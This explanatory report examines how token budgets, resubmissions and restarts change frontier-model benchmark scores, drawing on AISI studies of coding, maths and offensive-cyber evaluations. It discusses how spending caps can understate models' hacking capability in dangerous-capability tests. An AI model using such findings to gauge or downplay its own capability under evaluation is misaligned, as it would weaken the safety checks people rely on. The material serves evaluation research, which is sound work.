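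## Seven benchmarks at large token budgets

Most experiments on dividing a budget have covered one kind of task or fairly short attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave six leading models up to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, and added earlier data from two cybersecurity tests. They found large gains beyond the usual budgets on some benchmarks and almost none on others. Models could submit many answers within one attempt, so some of the gains come from extra chances to be right rather than from longer work.

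### The protocol

The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. These are the five main benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model does | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | Carries out tasks on a command line | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | Changes real software projects | 30 million |
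| FrontierMath | 12 | Solves expert-level mathematics problems | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 | Responds to medical conversations | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | Answers expert questions from many fields | 5 million |

On the first three benchmarks, the models could run commands and Python code, and programs checked the results. On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, they had no tools, and a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers. The researchers removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because an agent with many tries could guess the answers.

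The limits count all the text a model reads, including earlier turns, and all the text it writes. The researchers estimate that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro use about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. Whenever a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier turns.

Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five of the attempts, the software replied only that it had saved the answer. In the other five, it told the model whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer. After any submission that didn't end the attempt, a prompt asked the model to refine its answer or try something different. A judge model ended an attempt if three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing.

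An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. The curves therefore can't fall as the budget rises, even if an agent abandons a right answer, as some General AgentBench agents did.

The cybersecurity data came from separate runs, all with feedback. Ten models attempted 71 short hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens each, and five models attempted one long simulated attack on a company network with up to 100 million.

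### Gains beyond the usual budgets

To find out what larger budgets add, McFadyen and colleagues first had to estimate the usual ones. Of the 61 published sources they checked, 42 stated no token limit. For Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, they converted published time and turn limits into tokens using their own runs. The last column of this table divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which puts the benchmarks on a common scale:

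| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Increase | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 | 0.1 |

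McFadyen and colleagues conclude that both software benchmarks have little left to gain beyond their usual budgets. That is consistent with the SWE-Bench Pro results, but Terminal-Bench gained only 1.3 points mainly because its budget rose by little more than a third. Relative to the budget increase, its scores were rising almost as fast as those on FrontierMath.

Using 7.3 million tokens as the usual budget also makes Terminal-Bench scores appear to rise less with extra tokens than they do. That budget matches a time limit of 3.3 hours, the longest for any task, while the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, starts from a lower baseline and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

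On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger budget mostly let the models submit more answers. They had no tools and could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, so they had little other use for 5 million tokens. Scores rose by 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and by 8.3 points when they were not.

The estimates of usual budgets leave out the number of submissions allowed, which is one in the published evaluations that state it. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the token limit added 0.3 points, while allowing more than one submission added 14.4, raising the score from about 53% to 67%. An evaluation that accepts a single answer would not measure the gain from extra submissions at any token limit.

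The first-submission score may differ slightly from the score in a one-answer evaluation, though. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in a review of capability metrics that agents may work differently depending on the budget and scoring rule they expect. A model that expects another chance may submit sooner.

### Where the curves level off

To decide whether a curve had reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues measured its growth over the last doubling of the budget:

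growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log10(2)

Growth of less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens counted as a plateau. Since log10(2) is about 0.301, the last doubling of tokens in a plateau added less than about 0.3 points.

At 10 million tokens, all six models tested on Terminal-Bench were still improving, as were all ten on the hacking exercises and three of the five on the network attack. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, only Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving without feedback, while both it and Claude Opus 4 were still improving with feedback. Results on SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

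A few successes can determine whether a curve counts as still rising under this definition. Each FrontierMath curve comes from only 60 attempts, five at each of 12 problems, so one success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points, or 5.5 points per tenfold increase in budget. Each SWE-Bench Pro curve comes from 500 attempts, and two late successes are enough for it to count as still rising.

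The reasons why attempts ended are better evidence about the plateaus. These are the figures for attempts with feedback:

| Benchmark | Solved | Stopped for repeating an answer | Ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |

Only the failures in the last column were cut off by the token cap, so they are the only ones a higher cap could have turned into successes under the same stopping rule. However high the cap, this could have added at most 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 13.2 points on Terminal-Bench. SWE-Bench Pro scores plateaued because agents kept giving the same wrong answer, which a different prompt or a fresh start might have changed.

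Faulty tasks may also have held scores down on SWE-Bench Pro. All six models solved the same 71 of its 100 tasks at least twice. With ten attempts of up to 3 million tokens each, a model solved about 70 on average, so most of the remaining 29 seem to have been out of reach for every model. OpenAI audited the benchmark in 2026 and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The plateau near 70% may therefore not be a limit of the models, although the similar proportions don't prove that the broken tasks are the unsolved ones.

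Terminal-Bench 2.0 had similar problems. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Correcting them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking. The largest improvement was for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the AISI experiment, running in Anthropic's Claude Code (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Scores have risen since then, and in September 2026 the top entry for the corrected version on Harbor Hub, which hosts the benchmark's official leaderboard, scored 87.4%.

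Terminal-Bench has since changed how it sets limits. For version 4.0, it ran the tasks with ample time and computing resources, then chose limits that did not affect the scores.

Finding a plateau this way takes many tokens. The main AISI experiment allowed for up to 329 billion, although most attempts stopped early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a tool that ends repeated runs once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks such as MATH, it made 57–97% of the planned runs unnecessary. It collects more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be the most important result. Each attempt still has to be long enough, since the tool only reduces the number of attempts.

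### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves new tasks, succeeds more often on tasks that older models could already solve, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent attempts. Requiring two excludes a single lucky success.
- **Reliability** is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within a model's reach.
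- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks.

They then estimated how each quantity changed with release date for a task of average difficulty. The changes from the oldest model to the newest were:

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
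| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

The researchers conclude that reach and reliability accounted for most of the progress. Those gains were more consistent across benchmarks, but the analysis has no common scale for comparing token savings with increases in success rate. Some of the savings were large, with models using about half as many tokens on HealthBench and about a quarter as many on the hacking exercises.

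Newer models also solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens and so hide an improvement in efficiency. To account for this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the tasks that every model could solve. The token savings remained on all four benchmarks where they had found them. FrontierMath had only four problems that every model could solve, too few for the test.

Reach and reliability overlap. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has a 26% chance of at least two successes in ten, while one that succeeds in 50% has a 99% chance. A task can therefore come within reach because a newer model is more reliable, even if the older one could sometimes solve it. Efficiency can also extend reach, because an agent that needs fewer tokens is less likely to hit the limit before it finishes.

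Progress was also uneven. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

AISI also concludes that newer models gain more from additional tokens, which would make fixed-budget scores increasingly misleading. The evidence for this varies by benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast each model's score grew with the logarithm of the budget once it first passed 5%. The rank correlation between this growth rate and release date was 0.94 on the hacking exercises and 0.60 on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but between −0.07 and 0.20 on the other three benchmarks. On those three, newer models mostly started higher or succeeded sooner, but did not gain noticeably more from each increase in tokens.

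### Resubmission and feedback

The number of submissions affected scores on every main benchmark. The table shows how far the score rose from the first submission to the best one, and how many submissions it took to get 90% of that gain:

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions for 90% of the gain (without / with feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 3 / 3 |
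| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points | 14 / 5 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points | 4 / 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 12 / 13 |

When the researchers compared attempts at the same tasks, feedback clearly raised the chance of eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On those two benchmarks, successful attempts took slightly more submissions on average with feedback than without it. Feedback seems to have helped by keeping agents searching when they would otherwise have settled on a wrong answer.

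Resubmission with feedback is a form of repeated sampling. An agent that gives ten answers to an exam question and learns each time whether it was right has had ten chances, even though the evaluation records one attempt. These chances are not independent, because the agent can see its earlier answers. This can help it avoid repeating wrong ones. If an agent is choosing among five equally plausible answers, five independent guesses include the right one 67% of the time, while five guesses without repeats always include it. But seeing its earlier answers may also keep the agent stuck on one idea, which is less of a risk when each attempt starts fresh.

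The pass@1 that McFadyen and colleagues report is therefore much higher than the score for a single answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' first submissions were right about 24% of the time, but 41.7% of attempts contained a correct submission. This kind of feedback is realistic for a programmer with a full set of tests, but someone with an open research question usually has no way to check whether an answer is right.

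Without feedback, the gains depend on the scoring rule, because neither the model nor a user would know which submission was correct. The researchers therefore rescored those attempts by their first or last submission, which lowered the results on most benchmarks. HealthBench scores fell most, because models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct solution kept it, so scoring the last submission made no difference. In a small pilot, having a language model choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

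Part of the apparent decline on HealthBench may come from grading errors. If a grader makes random errors, the highest of several scores will usually be above the last one, even when the answers are equally good.

### One attempt or ten

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one attempt using the whole token budget with ten attempts using a tenth of it each. The scores below are for the full budget on each benchmark:

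| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts | Total budget at which ten overtake one | Tokens per attempt at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 | 2,300 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 | 22,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million | 0.5–1 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million | 0.9–1 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million | 2.3–3 million |

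A medical answer fits into a couple of thousand tokens, so new attempts help almost immediately, while an agent that has to explore a codebase needs far more tokens before another attempt is worthwhile.

On short coding tasks, the order can be reversed. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same total token budget either for independent attempts or for a loop in which it revised one program using feedback. With 1,000 tokens, independent attempts scored 80.0% and the loop 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, the loop led by 93.3% to 77.8%. A whole program takes very few tokens here, while revision needs enough for several rounds. The test had only 15 tasks, so the lead at 5,000 tokens amounts to two or three of them.

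In the AISI comparison, ten short attempts and one long attempt had the same token limit but did not necessarily use the same number of tokens. On every main benchmark, most failed single attempts ended because the agent repeated an answer, with part of their budget unused. On Humanity's Last Exam, only about 4% of attempts with feedback reached the 5-million-token limit. Ten attempts could keep using tokens after a single attempt had stopped. The results support restarting an agent that has stopped making progress, but they don't show that ten short attempts beat one long attempt that uses all its tokens. The comparison is closer to equal on Terminal-Bench, where 39% of failures with feedback ran out of tokens.

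The researchers measured performance at a tenth of the budget by checking whether each long attempt had produced a correct submission by then, rather than running separate short attempts. METR warns that the two methods give the same results only if an agent's behavior doesn't depend on how much budget it has left. An agent that knows it has a tight limit may combine steps or submit earlier, so separate short attempts might do better than these shortened ones.

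McFadyen and colleagues pooled the five attempts with feedback and the five without to get ten per task. They justify this by noting that every first submission comes before any feedback. But the comparison also counts correct answers on later submissions, where feedback can matter a great deal. On Humanity's Last Exam, 49.5% of attempts with feedback succeeded, which implies that about 34% of those without it did. Suppose an agent solves a question in 20% of attempts with feedback and never without it. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 89% with feedback, zero without it, and 67% in the pooled set. The published pass@10 therefore describes neither condition. The same overall pattern appeared in a secondary analysis of attempts without feedback, so pooling is unlikely to have created it.

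Each model has only ten recorded attempts per task, so its pass@10 on a task is either 0 or 1. On FrontierMath, six models and 12 problems make 72 combinations, and the gain of 2.8 points corresponds to two of them. The crossover there at 9–10 million tokens depends on the same small difference.

HealthBench shows the largest gain but is the hardest to interpret. Its scores are continuous, so the researchers counted an attempt as a success if its best score was above 0.38, the median over all attempts. Because the threshold is the median, about half of the attempts pass, and the single-attempt success rate is therefore 50.1%.

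Grading errors add to the problem. Compared with two stronger judges, GPT-4o-mini scored HealthBench answers more than 0.20 too high about 17% of the time and more than 0.20 too low about 18% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out, which is true for an average score but not for pass@10, because it needs only one success in ten. An answer that deserves 0.18 would pass the threshold about 17% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass 84% of the time if the errors were independent. The errors actually cluster on certain questions, which reduces the effect, but they could still account for a substantial part of the 28-point gain.

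The grader was much more accurate on Humanity's Last Exam. In a sample that the stronger judges rechecked, it accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 12% of the correct ones. The researchers calculate that false acceptances could add at most 0.5% over ten attempts. But attempts in that sample averaged about ten submissions each, so ten attempts give the grader roughly 100 chances to accept a wrong answer. On a question that a model never answers correctly, the chance of a false success is about 5%, or 24% at the upper end of the uncertainty range for the error rate. Even at 24%, false successes would not account for the whole 19-point gain, because that rate applies only to the unsolved questions.

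On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget. The rank correlation between release date and gain ranged from −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro to −0.73 on Terminal-Bench. With only six models, a correlation at least as strong as the Terminal-Bench one, in either direction, would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The agreement among the benchmarks adds some evidence, but the five results aren't independent because they come from the same six models.

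Restarts can be just as useful to a newer model even if they add fewer points to its score. If ten attempts raise an older model's score from 50% to 70% and a newer one's from 80% to 90%, the newer model gains half as many points, but the extra attempts remove 50% of its failures, compared with 40% of the older model's.

On FrontierMath, though, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all scored lower with ten attempts of 1 million tokens than with one attempt of 10 million. A lack of room for improvement can't explain lower scores. The models must have solved some problems only after working on them for more than a million tokens. With only 12 problems, however, the result could depend on one or two of them.

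## Spending caps in cyber tests and estimates of task length

Governments and AI companies test models' hacking skills partly to judge how dangerous the models are, so a spending cap that hides successes can make a model look safer than it is. AISI, which also ran the seven-benchmark study, found in 2026 that larger caps raised cyber scores, increased the estimated length of tasks that models could complete, and made progress look faster. The evidence for higher scores is strong, but the estimates of task length are based on only a few long tasks.

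### Successes after ten million tokens

Modest caps once seemed to have little effect on measured performance. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that all the models it examined did better with more tokens, but most levelled off far below their token limits.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that newer models did not fit this pattern. AISI and the security company Irregular each reran part of their private test suites. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used software that condensed earlier history to fit the model's memory. Older models improved with the larger budgets, but models released in November 2025 improved more. These newer models could make use of 10 to 50 times the field's usual budgets.

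In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve about another 8% of the tasks. The average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, but ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000 per model. AISI cautions that its samples were too small for precise success rates, and that it could not separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software.

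Spending caps affect results more in longer exercises. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, which nobody defends. No model AISI tested completed the exercise with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a new version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With a cap of a few million tokens, both models would probably have failed every attempt.

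### Why a cap stops the longest tasks first

In its July 2026 analysis, AISI took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found the fewest tokens that any model had used to solve each one. The number grew with the time a skilled person would need, roughly as

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^β

with β between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if β = 1, and 1.6 times as many if β = 0.7. As tasks get longer, they therefore become more likely to exceed any fixed cap.

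Suppose an agent always succeeds if it gets 1.5 million tokens for each hour a person would need, the rate implied by 30 million tokens for "The Last Ones". A test suite has eight tasks that would take a person 15 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and so on, doubling up to 32 hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the agent solves only the three shortest tasks, whether it attempts each one once or a thousand times. Its pass@k is 37.5% for every k, although it could complete all eight tasks with enough tokens. The cap alone causes this plateau, and all the failures are budget-censored.

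In this example, the agent solves one more task each time the cap doubles, until it solves all eight at 80 million tokens. AISI measured the same logarithmic pattern, but here it comes from the spacing of the tasks. If most of the tasks took a person less than an hour, the same agent's curve would flatten much earlier. The slope of a real curve therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the model.

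AISI's exponent, β, is uncertain. It is probably too low because the data include only tasks that some model solved within its budget, which leaves out those that need the most tokens. AISI also gives rounded examples in which a minute-long task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so a millionfold rise in tokens over that range would imply a β of about 1.8, well outside the fitted range.

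Token needs also vary greatly between models and tasks. At 1.5 million tokens per human hour, an eight-hour task would need 12 million tokens. Yet AISI reports that, with a cap of 2.5 million, Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's main cyber suite on every attempt. Each was estimated to take a human eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt under the same cap. It solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap, so its earlier failures on that task were due to the cap.

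### Time horizons at different budgets

A time horizon expresses a model's success rates as a length of task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluator fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time people need, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. On a logarithmic time scale, the usual logistic curve is

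chance of success = 1 / (1 + (h / h50)^b)

where h is the human time for the task, h50 is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon:

h80 = h50 / 4^(1/b)

If b = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. AISI uses the 80% horizon for its cyber tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of those tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

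To compare budgets, AISI fitted the curve to what it calls token-censored success rates. In the simplest version, a success counts only if it came within the budget. Suppose that four of five attempts at a task succeed, after 2, 6, 9 and 22 million tokens. The success rate is then 20% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, 60% with 10 million and 80% with 50 million. Calculating these rates for every task and fitting a separate curve for each budget gives a horizon for each. AISI's fit also includes a penalty, which in logistic models discourages extreme curves and can keep the estimate finite when a model solves nearly every task.

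The resulting horizon describes the model under a particular cap, because the fit counts any success after the cap as a failure. Since the same attempts are scored at every budget, luck in separate runs can't explain differences between budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares security agents by cost, recommends this kind of paired comparison for the same reason. However, an agent that knew about a tighter cap might have worked differently.

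When the token cap was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimated 80% horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. With a similarly low cap of 2 million tokens, the research firm Lyptus estimated a 50% horizon of roughly three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

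The 14-hour figure from July is probably an extrapolation. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours, and AISI wrote that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the July figure depends heavily on the penalty and the assumed shape of the curve. METR warns that its own estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks are too short.

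The 2-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with Claude Mythos Preview's perfect record on the six longest tasks under the same cap. Either the model failed often enough on shorter tasks to lower the curve, or the figure describes the general trend rather than the best model. Either way, the evidence that a higher cap lengthens the horizon is stronger than the evidence for a sevenfold increase.

The choice of cap also changes the apparent speed of progress. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower cap. If the trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. The steeper trend means that the higher cap increased newer models' horizons by a larger factor. But the newest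 models' horizons are also closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, where the estimates are least reliable.

### Larger tasks and heavier spending

A model that uses more tokens may be completing larger tasks or using more tokens on tasks of the same size. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by Ryan Greenblatt, separates the two by comparing the cost of running the model with the cost of paying a person. Suppose a model costs $1 to run on a task that would cost $100 in human labour, and a newer model costs $10 to run on a task that would cost $1,000. Both cost 1% as much as the human labour. If the newer model instead cost $10 to run on the original $100 task, the share would rise to 10%. Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from a rise in this share.

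The distinction matters for forecasts because if a model's cost keeps rising as a share of human cost, the model will soon cost more than a person. Greenblatt expects a model's cost to grow in line with the length of the task at first, and then much faster as the model nears its limits. He suggests that doubling the time horizon might take eight times the compute in some areas. He suspects that most progress during 2025 came from completing larger tasks at a similar share of human cost. His graphs use invented data, so they illustrate this idea but don't test it.

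AISI's results provide a partial test. An exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 implies that token use grows no faster than human time, in which case token cost doesn't become a larger share of human cost on longer tasks. The horizon estimates are less favourable. Raising the cap 20-fold lengthened the frontier horizon only sevenfold, so the cap rose from 1.25 million tokens per hour of horizon to 3.6 million. By Greenblatt's definition, the gain came partly from reaching larger tasks and partly from allowing more spending per hour of work.

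Even the heavier spending may be cheap compared with human labour. If an attempt at "The Last Ones" cost $100 and succeeded 30% of the time, each success would cost $333 on average, while twenty hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $2,000.

### Curves that do flatten

In other cyber tests, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports these results from a joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested two openly released models on two sets of hacking challenges. One model often gave up early. The other persisted but used its extra tokens poorly, and in 29% of its attempts it repeated exactly the same tool call for at least three turns in a row.

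Faults in the test environment also contributed to the failures. On one task, both models failed all ten attempts, apparently because the test machine couldn't reach a file that the researchers could open in an ordinary browser. More tokens would not have fixed the connection, although a more capable model might have found a way around the problem.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of hacking challenges. Raising the number of attempts from 1 to 10 increased its success rate, as did raising the turn limit from 10 to 30, but both had diminishing returns. Long attempts often got stuck repeating a command, which a fresh attempt might have avoided. Extra attempts matter only when an attacker can start again from the same state, so pass@1 is the better measure if a failed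 login locks the account.

The effect of a larger budget also depends on the type of task. In *Beyond Success Rate*, larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of offensive challenges, but did not meaningfully improve results on BOTS v1, a defensive investigation exercise. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the defensive exercise, yet cost less and used fewer tokens than some lower-scoring models. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as they can when an exploit either works or fails.

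Some tasks should remain unsolved at any realistic budget. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests whether models can break cryptographic schemes, and includes full-strength schemes as controls. When the time limit rose from 2 hours to 16, Claude Mythos 5 solved 47 of the 49 first-tier tasks, up from 42. The paper attributes the gains to extra time for building and running attacks, not to new cryptanalytic ability. Many of the remaining failures on the whole benchmark were on controls or needed more computation than 16 hours allowed, so a plateau below 100% is expected.

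*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) finds diminishing returns in every release period studied. However, its curves connect different models grouped by token use, and many of the scores come from question-answering benchmarks. A model that uses more tokens than another may be less efficient. The curves are therefore weak evidence about how much a single agent would gain from a larger budget on a long cyber task.

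### Which budget a safety evaluation should use

A safety threshold based on a success rate is incomplete without a token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If success rises steadily with the logarithm of tokens, this model would cross a 20% threshold at about 14 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million would report a 5% success rate, far below the threshold.

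The 5% figure also doesn't determine what many short attempts would achieve. For the price of one 50-million-token attempt, an attacker could make roughly 25 attempts of 2 million tokens. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success on every task, the chance of at least one success on a given task would be 72%. But if the model always solved the same 5% of tasks and the cap blocked the rest, the 25 attempts would still solve only 5%. A threshold meant to cover both possibilities needs results for individual tasks, with limits on both k and T.

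Another approach is to match the budget to what an attacker could spend. In the lecture *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (2026) points out that safety evaluations typically spend less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million. The gap is a factor of 100,000, or about 17 doublings. In AISI's example, each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points, so a straight line would pass 100% after about 13 more doublings. The line must flatten somewhere in that range, but the cheap tests don't show where.

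Brown argues that evaluators can't close this gap by testing alone, because the only certain way to learn what an agent can do in a month is to run it for a month. He proposes that safety evaluations project performance to higher budgets. In the abstract of another talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he also calls for companies to update their safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy use. Projecting performance is difficult because, as Jorgensen and colleagues found, it is hard to predict which tasks a new model will solve for the first time.

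Falling prices give evaluators a reason to measure successes that few people can yet afford. Brown suggests that what costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, which would be an unusually fast fall of 10,000-fold. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index of model ability has been falling about 73-fold per year, although estimates vary widely. At that rate, a 10,000-fold fall would take a little over two years.

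Thresholds based on training compute have a related problem, because a model below the limit may become more capable when it uses more tokens on each task. Ruiloba Portilla compares models whose training compute differed by a factor of ten. To reach the same score on difficult science questions, the models with less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many as the 111,000 the others needed. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain useful but should allow for such gains. The trade-off between training compute and tokens may be quite different for long agent tasks.

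For most users, success at an extreme price matters little. Suppose an attempt costs $0.50 and succeeds 5% of the time, while a longer one costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time. If a success is worth $20, the short attempt has an expected profit of $0.50 and the long one an expected loss of $4. If a success is worth $1,000, the long attempt is far better. METR, in its July 2026 review of capability metrics, describes a score of this kind, which gives each agent its best possible value after subtracting costs. The same review describes the "expenditure horizon", the highest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same amount to spend:

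expenditure horizon = the largest x for which agent score(x) ≥ human score(x)

This metric uses the whole performance curve, but has no finite value if the agent is better at every budget.

Irregular proposes choosing the cap with the lowest average cost per success. This cost is high at very low caps, because almost no attempts succeed, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. The cap that minimizes it is a sensible choice for a buyer but can be too low for a safety evaluation. If the success rate is 20% at $4 per attempt and 30% at $10, the cost per success is lower at $4, but a test capped there misses successes that a well-funded attacker could obtain.

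AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap to compare models over time, and tests frontier models with much larger budgets to measure what they can do. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's performance has stopped rising as the budget grows. Wei and colleagues similarly recommend increasing both attempts and turns until success levels off, and publishing evidence that it has. When a test ends before that point, its success rate is only a lower bound on what the model can do.
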